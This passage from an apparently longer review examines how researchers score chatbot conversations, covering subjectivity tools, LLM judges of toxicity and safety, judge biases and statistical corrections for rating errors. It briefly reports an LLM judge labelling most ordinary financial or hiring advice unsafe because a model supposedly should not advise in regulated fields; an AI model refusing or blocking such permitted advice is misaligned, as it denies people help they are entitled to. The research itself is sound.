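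The best score in each language also overstates how well a researcher can expect a tool to perform, because the researcher has to choose one before knowing which will score highest. QU-NLP, the team that came first in English and Romanian, scored only 0.41 in Greek.

Teams in the competition used both lexicons and prompted language models. One team added the MPQA lexicon and other hand-made features to a simple classifier and came last in English, with a score of 0.55, although the lexicon may not have been the reason. The CEA-LIST team tried several prompted language models as well as trained classifiers, and came first in Arabic and Polish and third in English. The best English system was a trained classifier. Newer language models may do better than those the teams used in 2025, but inconsistent labels would still be a problem.

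For dialogue, researchers also need a way to turn sentence labels into a score for a whole reply. The browser assistant, whose classifier was trained on data from the 2023 edition of the CheckThat! task, reports the percentage of sentences that are subjective. A reply with one line of sympathy and four factual sentences would score 20%. TextBlob's score isn't comparable because it averages over the words in its word list, and it might give the same reply 0.8 if most of the listed words were in the line of sympathy.

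### Personas that language models write

Many simulated conversations begin with a persona, a short profile of an invented person for a language model to play. For *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used six open models to generate roughly a million personas of US residents. The simplest type needed no language model and gave only census facts such as age, sex, race and state. In the next type, a model added facts such as income and occupation from fixed lists. A third type also included open-ended details such as politics and hobbies, and the most elaborate was a free-form description.

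TextBlob's subjectivity scores rose as the models supplied more detail, and the personas became more positive. Words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were common in the free-form descriptions, but words about hardship were absent.

The design accounts for part of the rise in subjectivity, because the third type adds preferences and political views, which are private states. The rise may also partly reflect how TextBlob works. A bare list of ages and states contains few adjectives, so it will score close to 0, and any ordinary prose will score higher. A sentence such as "She is proud of her heritage" reports a character's feeling, which may not count as subjective under the CheckThat! rules.

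Li and colleagues then had the personas vote in simulated elections. The more a model had written, the further the results shifted left, until in one simulation of the 2024 election every state voted Democratic. They suggest that the positive, emotional descriptions contributed to this. That is plausible, but the richer personas also contained more information about politics and work, which could have changed the votes by itself. Rewriting the same personas in flat, factual language and rerunning the election would help separate the two explanations.

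### Detecting emotional or opinionated chatbots

Luna-Jiménez, Gil-Martín and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating emotional and subjective responses in synthetic art-related dialogues*, tested tools on dialogue itself. They had GPT-3.5 write dialogues about paintings between a museum visitor and an expert chatbot. For half of the dialogues, they told GPT-3.5 to make the expert express emotions and opinions, and for the other half, to keep the expert neutral. They then tested whether the tools could identify which instruction each dialogue came from.

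In their first method, Luna-Jiménez and colleagues averaged TextBlob's subjectivity scores over the expert's turns and applied a threshold. They also tried adding a threshold for the strength of VADER's sentiment score, but this didn't improve the best result. In the second method, they asked GPT-3.5 whether the expert expressed emotions and whether they gave opinions, and counted a yes to either as subjective.

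On 730 new dialogues, the rules were 68.4% accurate and the language model 82%. Guessing would get 50%. The paper's summary compares the language model's 82% with 79% for the rules, but the 79% comes from the 100 dialogues that the researchers used to choose the threshold. The rules were also very sensitive to the threshold. On those 100 dialogues, their accuracy was 62% with a threshold of 0.5, 79% with 0.6 and 57% with 0.7.

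These figures measure agreement with the instructions, and no person checked whether GPT-3.5 had followed them. In a published sample, the supposedly neutral expert says that a painting captures the French countryside "in a very beautiful way", and later declines to give a personal opinion. The study would count it as an error if a judge flagged this dialogue as subjective, even though the judge would be right by any ordinary definition. GPT-3.5 flagged 79 of the roughly 365 neutral dialogues in the larger test as subjective, and some of those flags may have been correct.

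Using GPT-3.5 as both writer and judge could have the opposite effect. If the model misclassifies "very beautiful" as a neutral description, it may write the phrase in a neutral expert's lines and then fail to flag it. Human labels on even 100 of the dialogues would have helped show which error was more common.

### When a chatbot says "I feel"

Wiebe's definition assumes that a writer has private states to express, but people disagree about whether a chatbot that writes "I feel sad for you" has any. As with expressed empathy, researchers can score the wording alone, which lets them report that one chatbot uses more language of feeling and opinion than another, but not that it has more feelings or opinions.

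Phrases that sound subjective do not always express an opinion or feeling. "I'm happy to help" is usually a formula, like "I'm afraid that drink is alcoholic". "I think the hotline opens at nine" expresses uncertainty about a fact, and "I don't have personal opinions" mentions opinions only to deny having them. Researchers should decide how to label such phrases before they compare chatbots, because a chatbot that often starts replies with "I'm happy to help" could otherwise seem more subjective than others.

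Whether a high subjectivity score is good depends on what the user wants. People usually want an opinion when they ask which of two poems is better and facts when they ask whether two medicines interact. Before comparing scores, researchers can sort users' messages into requests for facts, requests for advice and accounts of personal trouble. If a new version of a chatbot is more subjective only when people describe their troubles, it may have improved. More subjective answers about medicines would be a reason to look for unsupported opinions.

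## Language models as raters, and how rating errors change findings

A language model can score text for any of the properties covered so far, including empathy and moral values. With Perspective about to close, LLM judges will probably take over most toxicity scoring too. On short texts, their scores are close to human ratings on average. The bigger danger for research is that a judge makes more mistakes on some kinds of text than on others. This can produce false differences between chatbots or false trends within conversations.

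### Setting up an LLM judge

To rate the toxicity of the sample replies to the person who reported their sister's boss, a researcher has to make at least six choices.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | "A toxic reply is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable." |
| Text to show | The reply alone, or the reply with the user's message |
| Scale | 1 (not at all toxic) to 7 (very toxic) |
| Examples | Reply E ("Damn right you reported him") with a rating of 1 |
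| Form of the answer | A single number |
| Model | The exact version, with its date |

Any of these can change the scores. The example in the table shows that friendly swearing is harmless, which the definition alone doesn't specify. If the model is given the user's message, it can detect that "You betrayed your sister" is aimed at someone who is already upset.

### How much the set-up matters

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested 120 judge designs each for sentiment and toxicity, covering every combination of three prompts, four scales and ten models. The shortest prompt contained little more than the task and the scale. The longest described every point on the scale and included many examples. Each judge rated about 500 single sentences written by Grok 4.1, an xAI model. The researchers compared these ratings with the average human rating on a scale from 1 to 7, converting the judges' other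 scales to match.

The study measured both bias and mean absolute error. Bias is the average of the tool's rating minus the human rating, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, regardless of direction. A tool that rates one sentence a point too high and another a point too low has a bias of 0 and a mean absolute error of 1.

| Tool | Size of bias | Mean absolute error |
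|---|---|---|
| LLM judges of sentiment, on average | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| VADER | 0.05 | 1.18 |
| TextBlob | 0.02 | 1.46 |
| LLM judges of toxicity, on average | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Perspective | 0.82 (too low) | 0.97 |
| Detoxify | 1.03 (too low) | 1.31 |

VADER and TextBlob had almost no bias, but their scores for a typical sentence differed from the human rating by more than a point. The LLM judges' scores for individual sentences were much closer to the human ratings.

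The comparison is unfair to Perspective and Detoxify. The researchers converted the classifiers' scores linearly from a 0–1 scale to a 1–7 scale, so a sentence that people rate 3 ("somewhat toxic") would need a score of 0.33 to match. But the scores estimate how likely a sentence is to be toxic, not how toxic it is. A mildly negative sentence that is very unlikely to count as toxic may reasonably score 0.05, which converts to 1.3. The result is good evidence that the two classifiers are poor at rating how toxic a sentence is, but weaker evidence that they fail to recognise toxic sentences.

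Changing only the scale shifted a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. The main cause was the scale from −3 to 3, on which judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that models treat 0 as "neutral". If a judge gives a harmless sentence a 0 for this reason, the rating becomes a 4 after conversion, which means "moderately toxic". Longer prompts reduced the problem. Switching among the other scales typically shifted toxicity ratings by only 0.07 points.

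Changing only the model shifted average toxicity ratings by up to 0.53 points and sentiment ratings by up to 0.39. No model consistently agreed most closely with people. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 ranked first in four of the 12 combinations of prompt and scale, but ninth out of ten in two others. Rewording the prompt may therefore change which model a study finds to be the best judge.

These shifts matter most when researchers compare results across studies. If one study uses a judge that rates too high and another uses one that rates too low, the gap between their results could come entirely from the judges.

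Averaging three judges based on different models cut the bias by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. Most of the benefit came from adding the second judge. Averaging works because the judges' errors partly cancel out, so it can't remove an error they all share.

### Which criteria judges agree on

Judges also agree much more on some criteria than on others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six language models answered six yes-or-no questions about GPT-4o-mini's replies. Some of the replies were to requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and the rest were to requests related to violence, crime or self-harm. The table shows agreement between the judges on the English replies, with raw agreement in brackets.

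| Question | Advice and decisions: alpha | Violence and crime: alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
| Is the reply safe? | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
| Does it include warnings? | 0.13 (82.2%) | 0.52 (80.6%) |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.54 (77.1%) | 0.52 (77.2%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85.4%) | 0.03 (53.8%) |

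The judges agreed slightly less than chance would predict on whether advice was safe. One reason is that Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields, while the other judges mostly accepted it. The prompt didn't define "safe", and the models applied different definitions. Asking a judge whether a reply is "appropriate" or "respectful" risks the same problem.

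Individual judges were also sometimes inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated one reply safe in English but rated its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, although the English version lacked them too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so their results can't show which judge was right.

Agreement between model judges is weak evidence of accuracy. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 open models on replies that people had written to hateful posts. When OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B judged which of two replies was more coherent, their kappa with each other was 0.76, but neither model's kappa with expert ratings was above 0.21.

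This gap probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they were. The experts rated each reply separately, and Alali and colleagues counted a pair as a tie if its two scores were equal, which happened in about half the pairs. A model that detected a small difference between two such replies would have been marked wrong. The models are also well behind the current best. Still, the 0.76 alone would have badly misled a researcher about how well the models matched the experts.

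### A trend that the judge created

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) provides the clearest case of a language model's rating errors changing a finding. The study used 1.25 million comments from news websites, each labelled by several crowd workers, usually four. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic, and 7.6% of comments met that threshold. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 answered the same question as the crowd and flagged 22.3%.

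Many of Haiku's extra flags were on comments that address someone directly. It flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". The table shows how often different raters flagged comments the crowd considered non-toxic, by how many times "you" or a related word such as "your" appeared.

| Rater | No such words | Four or more |
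|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| One crowd worker | 5.9% | 10.0% |

The pattern also appeared among comments of similar length, so length doesn't explain it. Detoxify's rate also more than tripled, but it rose by only about six percentage points, compared with 39 for Haiku.

These errors matter more because people say "you" more often when they are answering someone. Among the non-toxic comments, 23% of those that started a thread contained a second-person word, compared with 61% of those at least six replies deep. Haiku therefore made more false alarms deeper in the conversation. Toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies according to Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 points according to the crowd's. A researcher using Haiku would have found support for the common belief that arguments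 get nastier as they go on.

### Rewriting the pronouns

Comments that say "you" may differ from others in many ways, such as containing more questions or disagreements. To isolate the effect of the word itself, Yue and Vance wrote a program that replaced "you" with "they" or "them", "your" with "their", and so on. They applied it to all 24,116 comments with second-person words in a sample of about 60,000, then had Haiku label the original and rewritten versions in shuffled order.

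Haiku's trend was initially 1.23 points per level higher than the crowd's. Changing the pronouns reduced the difference to 0.40 points, removing two thirds of the error. When the researchers compared only comments within the same thread, the error disappeared. The results for Sonnet were similar.

A mechanical rewrite can produce clumsy English, which might itself affect a judge's ratings. So the researchers also had Sonnet paraphrase a smaller set of comments twice, once with "you" and once in the third person. Among clearly non-toxic replies deep in a thread, Haiku flagged 26.7% of the paraphrases with "you" and 18.1% of those in the third person. The researchers also tested the reverse change, and replacing "they" with "you" in other non-toxic replies at that depth raised the share Haiku flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%.

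Haiku may sometimes have been right and the crowd wrong. No crowd worker called the comment "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, but most people would call it an insult, and it is arguably ruder to the person's face than in the third person. Nobody re-rated the rewritten comments, so we don't know how much the change of pronoun mattered to human readers.

However, insults that the human raters missed could explain the rising trend in Haiku's flags only if they became more common deeper in a thread. There is little evidence of that, since the share of non-toxic comments that at least one rater had marked as insulting didn't rise with depth. In a separate set, where raters saw the comment being answered, toxicity also fell slightly with depth. Some of Haiku's flags may be correct, but the rising trend is almost certainly false.

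Three obvious fixes increased Haiku's errors. Telling Haiku that addressing someone as "you" isn't toxic by itself increased the error in the trend by 0.26 points per level, and letting the model reason at length before answering increased it by 0.83. Showing Haiku the comment being answered raised the error among replies from 1.29 to 1.59. The most effective change was to ask for ratings from 0 to 100 and flag only as many comments as the crowd had, but this still left an error of 0.39.

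Using a panel of models wouldn't necessarily help either, because all seven language models in the study over-flagged comments with words like "you". Even when each model flagged about as many comments as the crowd did, its false-alarm rate was 3.3 to 5.1 times as high on comments with at least four such words as on comments with none. The effect on the trend varied between models, and Google's Gemma 3 showed no clear false rise.

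### What happened in chatbot dialogues

Yue and Vance also tested Haiku on 78,874 turns from older conversations between crowd workers and chatbots. Human raters had labelled each turn as safe or unsafe. When asked about toxicity, Haiku flagged safe turns containing "you" 0.2 percentage points less often than safe turns without it, so the overall error from the news comments didn't appear. However, Haiku did flag turns with three or more second-person words more often than turns with none.

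Even if Haiku had over-flagged "you" in these dialogues, this would probably have had little effect on the trend, because the share of safe turns containing a second-person word changed little between the first turn and later ones. That share ranged from 56% to 75%, depending on the position in the conversation.

Haiku still got the trend wrong in a different way. The share of unsafe turns rose by 1.02 percentage points with each turn in the human labels, but by only 0.52 points in Haiku's labels when it answered a question about safety and could see the previous turn. An unsafe turn was 1.21 times as likely after another unsafe turn as after a safe one in the human labels, but 0.86 times as likely in Haiku's. A researcher relying on Haiku would have underestimated how quickly these conversations got worse and wrongly concluded that an unsafe turn was less likely after another unsafe turn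 than after a safe one.

### How uneven errors create a false difference

A simple example shows how the same problem can affect a comparison of two chatbots. Suppose that exactly 10% of each chatbot's replies are toxic. A tool catches 80% of the toxic replies from both. On Chatbot A's harmless replies it raises a false alarm 5% of the time, and on Chatbot B's, 10% of the time. Perhaps B swears more when it praises people. The tool's reported toxicity rates are:

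- Chatbot A: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5%
- Chatbot B: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 17%

Researchers have a standard way to correct for known error rates:

corrected rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a researcher measured the tool's error rates on Chatbot A and uses them for both:

- Chatbot A: (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 10%
- Chatbot B: (0.17 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 16%

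The correction is exact for A but badly wrong for B. It also increases the false difference from 4.5 percentage points to 6, because it divides by a number below one. Using B's own false-alarm rate would give (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10%.

The gap between 5% and 10% is modest compared with the gaps found in real tools. In the first HateBench study, Perspective's false-alarm rate was nearly three times as high on harmless texts from GPT-4 as on those from GPT-3.5.

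The standard correction also enlarged Haiku's false trend on the news comments, from a rise of 0.93 points per level to one of 2.02. Yue and Vance simulated the correction for 471 combinations of tool, dataset and finding, using 2,000 human labels each time. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in about 95% of repetitions, but for 89% of the combinations it did so in fewer than 90%.

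### Why high agreement can't rule this out

Before using an LLM judge, researchers usually check how well it agrees with people on a sample that mixes replies from all the chatbots. This shows how many mistakes the judge makes in total, but not how many it makes on each chatbot's replies. Suppose each chatbot in the example writes 2,000 replies. The table compares the tool with another that makes the same number of mistakes but spreads its false alarms evenly across the chatbots.

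| | Uneven false alarms | Even false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on Chatbot A | 90 | 135 |
| False alarms on Chatbot B | 180 | 135 |
| Reported toxicity, Chatbot A | 12.5% | 14.75% |
| Reported toxicity, Chatbot B | 17% | 14.75% |
| Overall accuracy | 91.25% | 91.25% |
| Overall kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The first tool produces a false difference and the second doesn't, but both have the same accuracy and kappa. Even a much higher kappa would not rule out a wrong finding. Yue and Vance proved that on their news comments, a judge with a kappa of 0.9 that flagged the right number of comments could still produce an estimate anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

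Choosing the language model that agrees best with the crowd can make a finding less accurate. Adding eight labelled examples to Haiku's prompt raised its agreement with the crowd (kappa) from 0.25 to 0.27, but also increased the error in its trend by 0.29 points per level. When all seven language models flagged about as many comments as the crowd, the two that agreed best with the crowd had the largest errors in the trend.

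In six of the study's seven datasets, tools with higher agreement (kappa) still generally had smaller errors in the trend. No tool with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed a finding or produced a significant one where there was none. None of the language models reached that level on the news comments, where even a single crowd worker had a kappa of 0.43 with the other raters.

A more useful check is to compare false-alarm rates between the groups in the study. For two chatbots, a researcher could have people label a sample of each one's replies, then calculate the share of replies labeled harmless that the judge flags. This takes many labels. If the judge flags 5% of 200 harmless replies from one chatbot and 10% of 200 from the other, the margin of error for the difference is about five percentage points, as large as the difference itself.

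### Correcting results with a random sample

Researchers can avoid relying on the judge's error rates altogether. They score every reply with the judge, have people label a random sample from each chatbot, and use the sample to correct the total. This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all replies + average of (human label − judge's label) in the sample

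A label is 1 for toxic and 0 for not toxic. Here is the correction for the two chatbots with a sample of 1,000 replies from each, assuming the samples match the true rates exactly.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rate on all replies | 12.5% | 17% |
| Toxic replies in the sample, according to people | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged replies in the sample | 125 | 170 |
| Correction | −2.5 points | −7 points |
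| Corrected rate | 10% | 10% |

The correction measures the judge's total error separately for each chatbot, so it works whether the judge is biased against swearing, the word "you" or something nobody has thought of. But the sample that people label must be random. If they label only the replies that the judge flagged, they won't find the toxic ones it missed.

The human labels alone would also give 10% here, so the judge is useful only if it makes the estimate more precise. The simplest form of the correction does not always do this. For Chatbot B, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points with the 1,000 human labels alone and about 2.0 with the formula above, because the judge's many false alarms add more noise than information.

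A later version, called PPI++, solves this by giving the judge a weight *w*:

corrected rate = human rate in the sample + *w* × (judge's rate on all replies − judge's rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 leaves the judge out. For Chatbot B the best weight is about 0.45, which reduces the margin of error to about 1.5 points. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take roughly 1,450 labels, so a fairly mediocre judge saves about 450 labels. With this method, the margin of error for the difference between A and B is about two points, small enough to rule out the false gap of 4.5.

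Design-based supervised learning, which Naoki Egami and colleagues introduced in the same year, applies a similar correction to each text. This makes it convenient for studying trends and relationships as well as simple rates. The researcher starts with a predicted probability that each text is toxic. For texts that people have labelled, the researcher then adjusts the prediction:

corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of being in the sample

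Suppose ten similar toxic replies each have a prediction of 0.3, and one in ten replies goes to human raters. The labelled reply gets a corrected value of 0.3 + (1 − 0.3) / 0.1 = 7.3. This value means nothing on its own, but the other nine replies keep their 0.3, so the average is (7.3 + 9 × 0.3) / 10 = 1, which is correct. The researcher can use the corrected values to test whether toxicity rises during a conversation.

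### What the human labels cost

The labels needn't be expensive for short texts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff paid participants an average of £9.95 an hour and told them that rating 50 sentences would take about ten minutes. At that speed, four ratings for each of 1,000 sentences would take about 13 hours and cost around £130, before any recruitment fees. Long chatbot replies or expert raters would cost more, and comparing ten chatbots would take ten such samples.

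Detecting a small trend takes many more labels than detecting a large difference. Yue and Vance's Threadsafe method asks people to label the comments that affect the finding most and whose labels are hardest to predict. In simulations on the news comments, the margin of error for the trend was 1.34 points per level with 250 labels, 0.54 with 1,000 and 0.16 with 8,000. A thousand labels were therefore enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93, but even 8,000 were too few to distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no change.

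For the same number of labels, Threadsafe's margins of error for trends like this were typically about three quarters as wide as those of design-based supervised learning. Prediction-powered inference also produced 95% intervals that contained the true value too rarely when samples were small. With 250 labels, they contained it in 89% of simulations on average, and in only 55% in the worst case. This happened mostly when a few comments in short threads had a large influence on the result, because a small random sample often missed them. An ordinary random sample is less likely to cause this problem in a simple comparison of toxicity rates between chatbots, where every reply counts equally. Threadsafe's developers ran these tests themselves, on the same datasets they had used to choose its settings.

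None of these methods can correct the human labels. The original raters of one set of replies saw each reply alone and called 7.2% toxic, while raters who could also see the comment being answered called 1.2% toxic. A correction based on either group's labels would reproduce that group's standard. Similarly, crowdworkers rating empathy often saw validation in replies that experts found dismissive, so correcting an empathy judge with crowdworkers' labels will produce scores as generous as the crowdworkers' own.

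## Studies that score conversations on several dimensions

A toxicity score can match human labels well and still miss discrimination that is politely worded. Dammu, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *They are uncultured*, found many examples of this in text written by language models. They had eight models finish a conversation between two colleagues about a job applicant. In the opening lines, one colleague mentions that the applicant seems qualified and appears to be Black or, in other versions, Dalit. Both colleagues are White in the first case and Brahmin in the second. (Brahmins have long held positions of power in India's caste system, which confined Dalits to menial work.) The prompt didn't ask for anything harmful.

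### Covert harm in conversations about hiring

Perspective's toxicity scores for these 1,920 conversations averaged 0.13 in the caste set and 0.11 in the race set, well below the 0.3 at which its developers recommended a human check. Detoxify's averages rounded to 0.00. A politeness tool gave both sets an average of 0.55, where 0.5 is neutral. Yet in one conversation, a colleague objects that "we can't have a Dalit teaching our children".

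To detect remarks like this, Dammu and colleagues defined seven kinds of covert harm, mostly taken from psychological theories about threats between social groups.

| Label | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| Categorization threat | The colleagues stereotype or judge the applicant by their group |
| Morality threat | They question the group's morals |
| Competence threat | They question the group's ability |
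| Realistic threat | They treat the group as a danger to their own safety, wealth or power |
| Symbolic threat | They treat the group as a danger to their values |
| Disparagement | They suggest that the group is inferior |
| Opportunity harm | They become less willing to hire the applicant because of their group |

Under this scheme, 69% of the caste conversations and 48% of the race conversations contained at least one covert harm. The average toxicity scores barely reflected the harm or the gap between caste and race.

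Three of the paper's authors labelled 100 conversations to check the scheme. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.72 overall, but ranged from 0.46 for realistic threat to 0.84 for opportunity harm. GPT-4-Turbo labelled the full set. On the 100 conversations, its yes-or-no labels were 76% to 93% accurate, depending on the kind of harm. Averaged over the seven labels, kappa was about 0.58 between the model and an author, and 0.61 between two authors. The model's figures are slightly too high because Dammu and colleagues chose the best of 31 prompts using the same 100 conversations.

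Counting conversations with "at least one" harm also gives the judge seven chances per conversation to raise a false alarm. If each label had a false-alarm rate of 5% and the errors were independent, the judge would flag 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, of harmless conversations. The actual share was probably much lower, since GPT-4-Turbo found no covert harm in GPT-3.5's conversations about race and almost none in its own. It may be biased toward its own output, but that wouldn't explain the high rates it found for the other models.

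Perspective may have failed partly because of its 501-character limit, since the conversations could be about 2,000 characters long. But Detoxify can process much more text and gave even lower scores, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The study is good evidence that toxicity and politeness scores miss this kind of discrimination, but weaker evidence that detecting it takes seven labels. One remark can fit several labels. For example, refusing to hire Dalits because they are "not reliable" stereotypes the group, questions its morals and denies the applicant a job. Asking only whether the colleagues discriminate might have found most of the same conversations. The models are also old, so the percentages may not describe current ones.

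### An older test with five pass rates

Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Are Personalized Stochastic Parrots More Dangerous?*, that a model could look safe on one measure and much worse on another. They had four dialogue systems, including the ChatGPT of the time, respond in the style of 162 personas, from doctors to named political figures. Automatic tools then passed or failed each reply on five measures.

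| Measure | A reply passes if | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | It contains no offensive language | 94% |
| Toxic continuation | Perspective scores it below 0.5 after a toxic prompt | 83% |
| Toxic agreement | Its sentiment is neutral or negative after a toxic prompt | 80% |
| Regard | Its regard is neutral or positive | 70% |
| Stereotype agreement | Its sentiment is neutral or negative after a stereotype | 61% |

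The models seem to have had a serious problem with stereotypes that a test for offensive language would have missed, but the measure of stereotype agreement is poor. If a user says that mathematicians are geeks, the reply "Not at all, the ones I know are wonderful company!" would probably fail because it is cheerful, while "Yes, and I can't stand them" would pass.

Wan and colleagues also used different prompts for different measures, so the 33-point gap between offensiveness and stereotype agreement is partly due to the prompts. Researchers who present several scores side by side should calculate them all from the same replies where possible.

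### Blame and sympathy in advice to men and women

In a more recent study, *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored each reply on several properties to test whether language models judge bad behaviour differently when a man admits to it than when a woman does. They used language models to write 1,298 scenarios and made two versions of each. In one scenario, the user keeps bees with a partner and has spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else. The user asks whether this was reasonable and what the partner should do.

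Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote advice for both versions. Gemini 3 Pro then scored every reply on six properties. The table shows how much higher or lower the average score was when the user was a man.

| Property of the advice | Conflicts with a partner | Other conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive or condemning words | +3.3 | +1.2 |
| Therapeutic or mitigating words | −1.3 | −0.9 |
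| Severity rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.40 | +0.04 |
| Share of the reply that shows empathy for the user | −9 points | −4 points |
| Share that corrects or lectures the user | +14 points | +9 points |
| Rate of placing all the blame on the user | +23 points | +6 points |

In conflicts outside relationships, the models rated the behaviour as almost equally serious for men and women, but the advice to men contained more blame and less empathy. Measuring only severity would have shown hardly any double standard. A toxicity score would probably not have shown the difference either, since advice can place all the blame on someone without being rude.

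The larger gaps in conflicts with a partner are harder to interpret. The man had a girlfriend and the woman had a boyfriend, so the models may have been reacting to the gender of the person harmed. In the other conflicts, only the user's gender changed, so the smaller gaps there are better evidence of a double standard about the user.

The six results are also not fully independent. One judge produced all six scores for a reply, so a general impression of harshness could have affected every score. More correction in a reply of a given length also leaves less room for empathy. If the judge applied the same double standard as the models it was scoring, its scores could have exaggerated the gaps.

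Si and colleagues checked for this by using GPT-5.4 as a second judge, which found a gap in the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons. Three volunteers also compared 200 pairs of replies without being told the user's gender. Their agreement with one another (kappa) ranged from 0.61 to 0.74, and the judge matched their majority view in 76% to 83% of cases. This supports the findings on punitive words, therapeutic words, lecturing and blame. The volunteers didn't rate severity or empathy, so only the two language models support the finding that women received more empathy.

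### Do extra scores help predict what people think of a reply?

The covert-harm and advice studies used extra measures to find problems. Another way to test a measure is to see whether it helps predict people's opinions of a conversation. Giorgi, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological Metrics for Dialog System Evaluation*, did this with five measures adapted from psychology:

- Emotional entropy is how evenly the emotional words in a text are spread over eight emotions.
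- Emotion matching is how closely a reply's ranking of those emotions follows that of the message before it.
- Language style matching is how similarly the two speakers use pronouns, articles and other function words.
- Agreeableness is an estimate of a personality trait from the chatbot's words.
- Empathy is an estimate of how much concern for others the writer would report in a questionnaire.

If *p* is the share of emotional wording that belongs to each emotion, then:

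emotional entropy = −sum of *p* × log₂(*p*)

A reply whose emotional words all express joy has an entropy of 0. An even split between joy and sadness gives 1, and an even spread over all eight emotions gives 3. The measure doesn't depend on which emotions the words express, so a purely angry reply also scores 0.

The researchers compared the new measures with seven existing ones. Some of these check how similar a reply is to a reference answer, while others estimate qualities such as how human it seems. The new measures correlated only weakly with the existing ones, so they were measuring something different, though it could be irrelevant. The more important test was whether they helped predict human ratings of how appropriate each reply was.

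The next table shows how much of the variation in those ratings the scores could predict, adjusted for the number of scores. The older data came from a 2021 competition on evaluating dialogue systems, and the newer data came from 63 conversations that lab members had with ChatGPT, GPT-3 and BlenderBot, an earlier chatbot from Meta.

| Data | Existing measure | Alone | With three new measures |
|---|---|---|---|
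| Older | BARTScore | 7.2% | 19.0% |
| Older | USL-H | 10.4% | 21.5% |
| Older | DialogRPT | 18.8% | 31.5% |
| Newer | USL-H | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Newer | DialogRPT | 13.3% | 14.4% |

Entropy and the two matching scores clearly improved predictions on the older data, but the gains on the newer data were small. Not all three measures helped much. Adding emotion matching to BARTScore raised its figure only from 7.2% to 7.3%, while adding entropy raised it to 13.8%. Entropy might have helped partly because longer replies tend to mention more emotions, so a comparison with word count would have been useful.

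Giorgi and colleagues calculated agreeableness and empathy only for whole conversations and had too few of them to tell whether the measures helped. In the newer data, adding both measures to DialogRPT lowered the adjusted figure from 18.0% to 16.1%.

The empathy measure is especially doubtful. Its developers trained it on people's Facebook posts and questionnaire answers, and its estimates correlated with those answers at only 0.26. The estimates therefore account for about 7% of the variation between people (0.26² ≈ 0.07), even on the kind of text the measure was built for. The paper's conclusion that ChatGPT "lacks empathy" doesn't establish how much empathy its replies expressed, let alone how much newer versions express.

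### When people prefer toxic replies

*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) studies 7,960 conversations that people in 74 countries had with 21 language models. In each conversation, a person wrote an opening message, saw two to four replies from different models and rated every reply on a 100-point slider.

All the scores came from Perspective. Besides toxicity, it offered experimental scores for constructive qualities such as respect, compassion, curiosity, reasoning (making specific, well-argued points) and nuance (including several points of view). The reasoning and nuance scores overlapped so much that the researchers multiplied them into a single measure.

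Reasoning and nuance were the best predictors of what people liked, ahead of respect, compassion and curiosity. For each increase of 0.1 in the combined score, the odds that a reply would be someone's favourite rose by about 11%. (The paper gives 18%, because it takes a tenth of the effect of a full one-point increase. The effect compounds, so that method overstates small changes.)

An increase of 0.1 in toxicity raised the odds of a reply being the favourite by about 8%, but lowered its rating by about 6%. Both could be true if toxic replies divided people. Suppose three people rate a toxic reply 80, 80 and 5, and all rate a bland one 70. Two of the three prefer the toxic reply, but its average rating is only 55.

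The preference for toxic replies was clear only in conversations on topics that users considered controversial. Users may have preferred replies that engaged with a sensitive subject, rather than rudeness itself. Such replies are more likely to contain words that raise Perspective's score than replies that avoid the subject. Human labels for the high-scoring replies would help separate these explanations.

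Toxic messages tended to get more toxic replies, as in other studies, but the replies also scored higher for compassion. Measuring toxicity alone would have made the models seem only more hostile. Users who wrote toxic messages also rated toxic replies more highly, so a chatbot that learned from an individual's ratings could become more hostile toward users who were already hostile.

### The closest match in choice of measures

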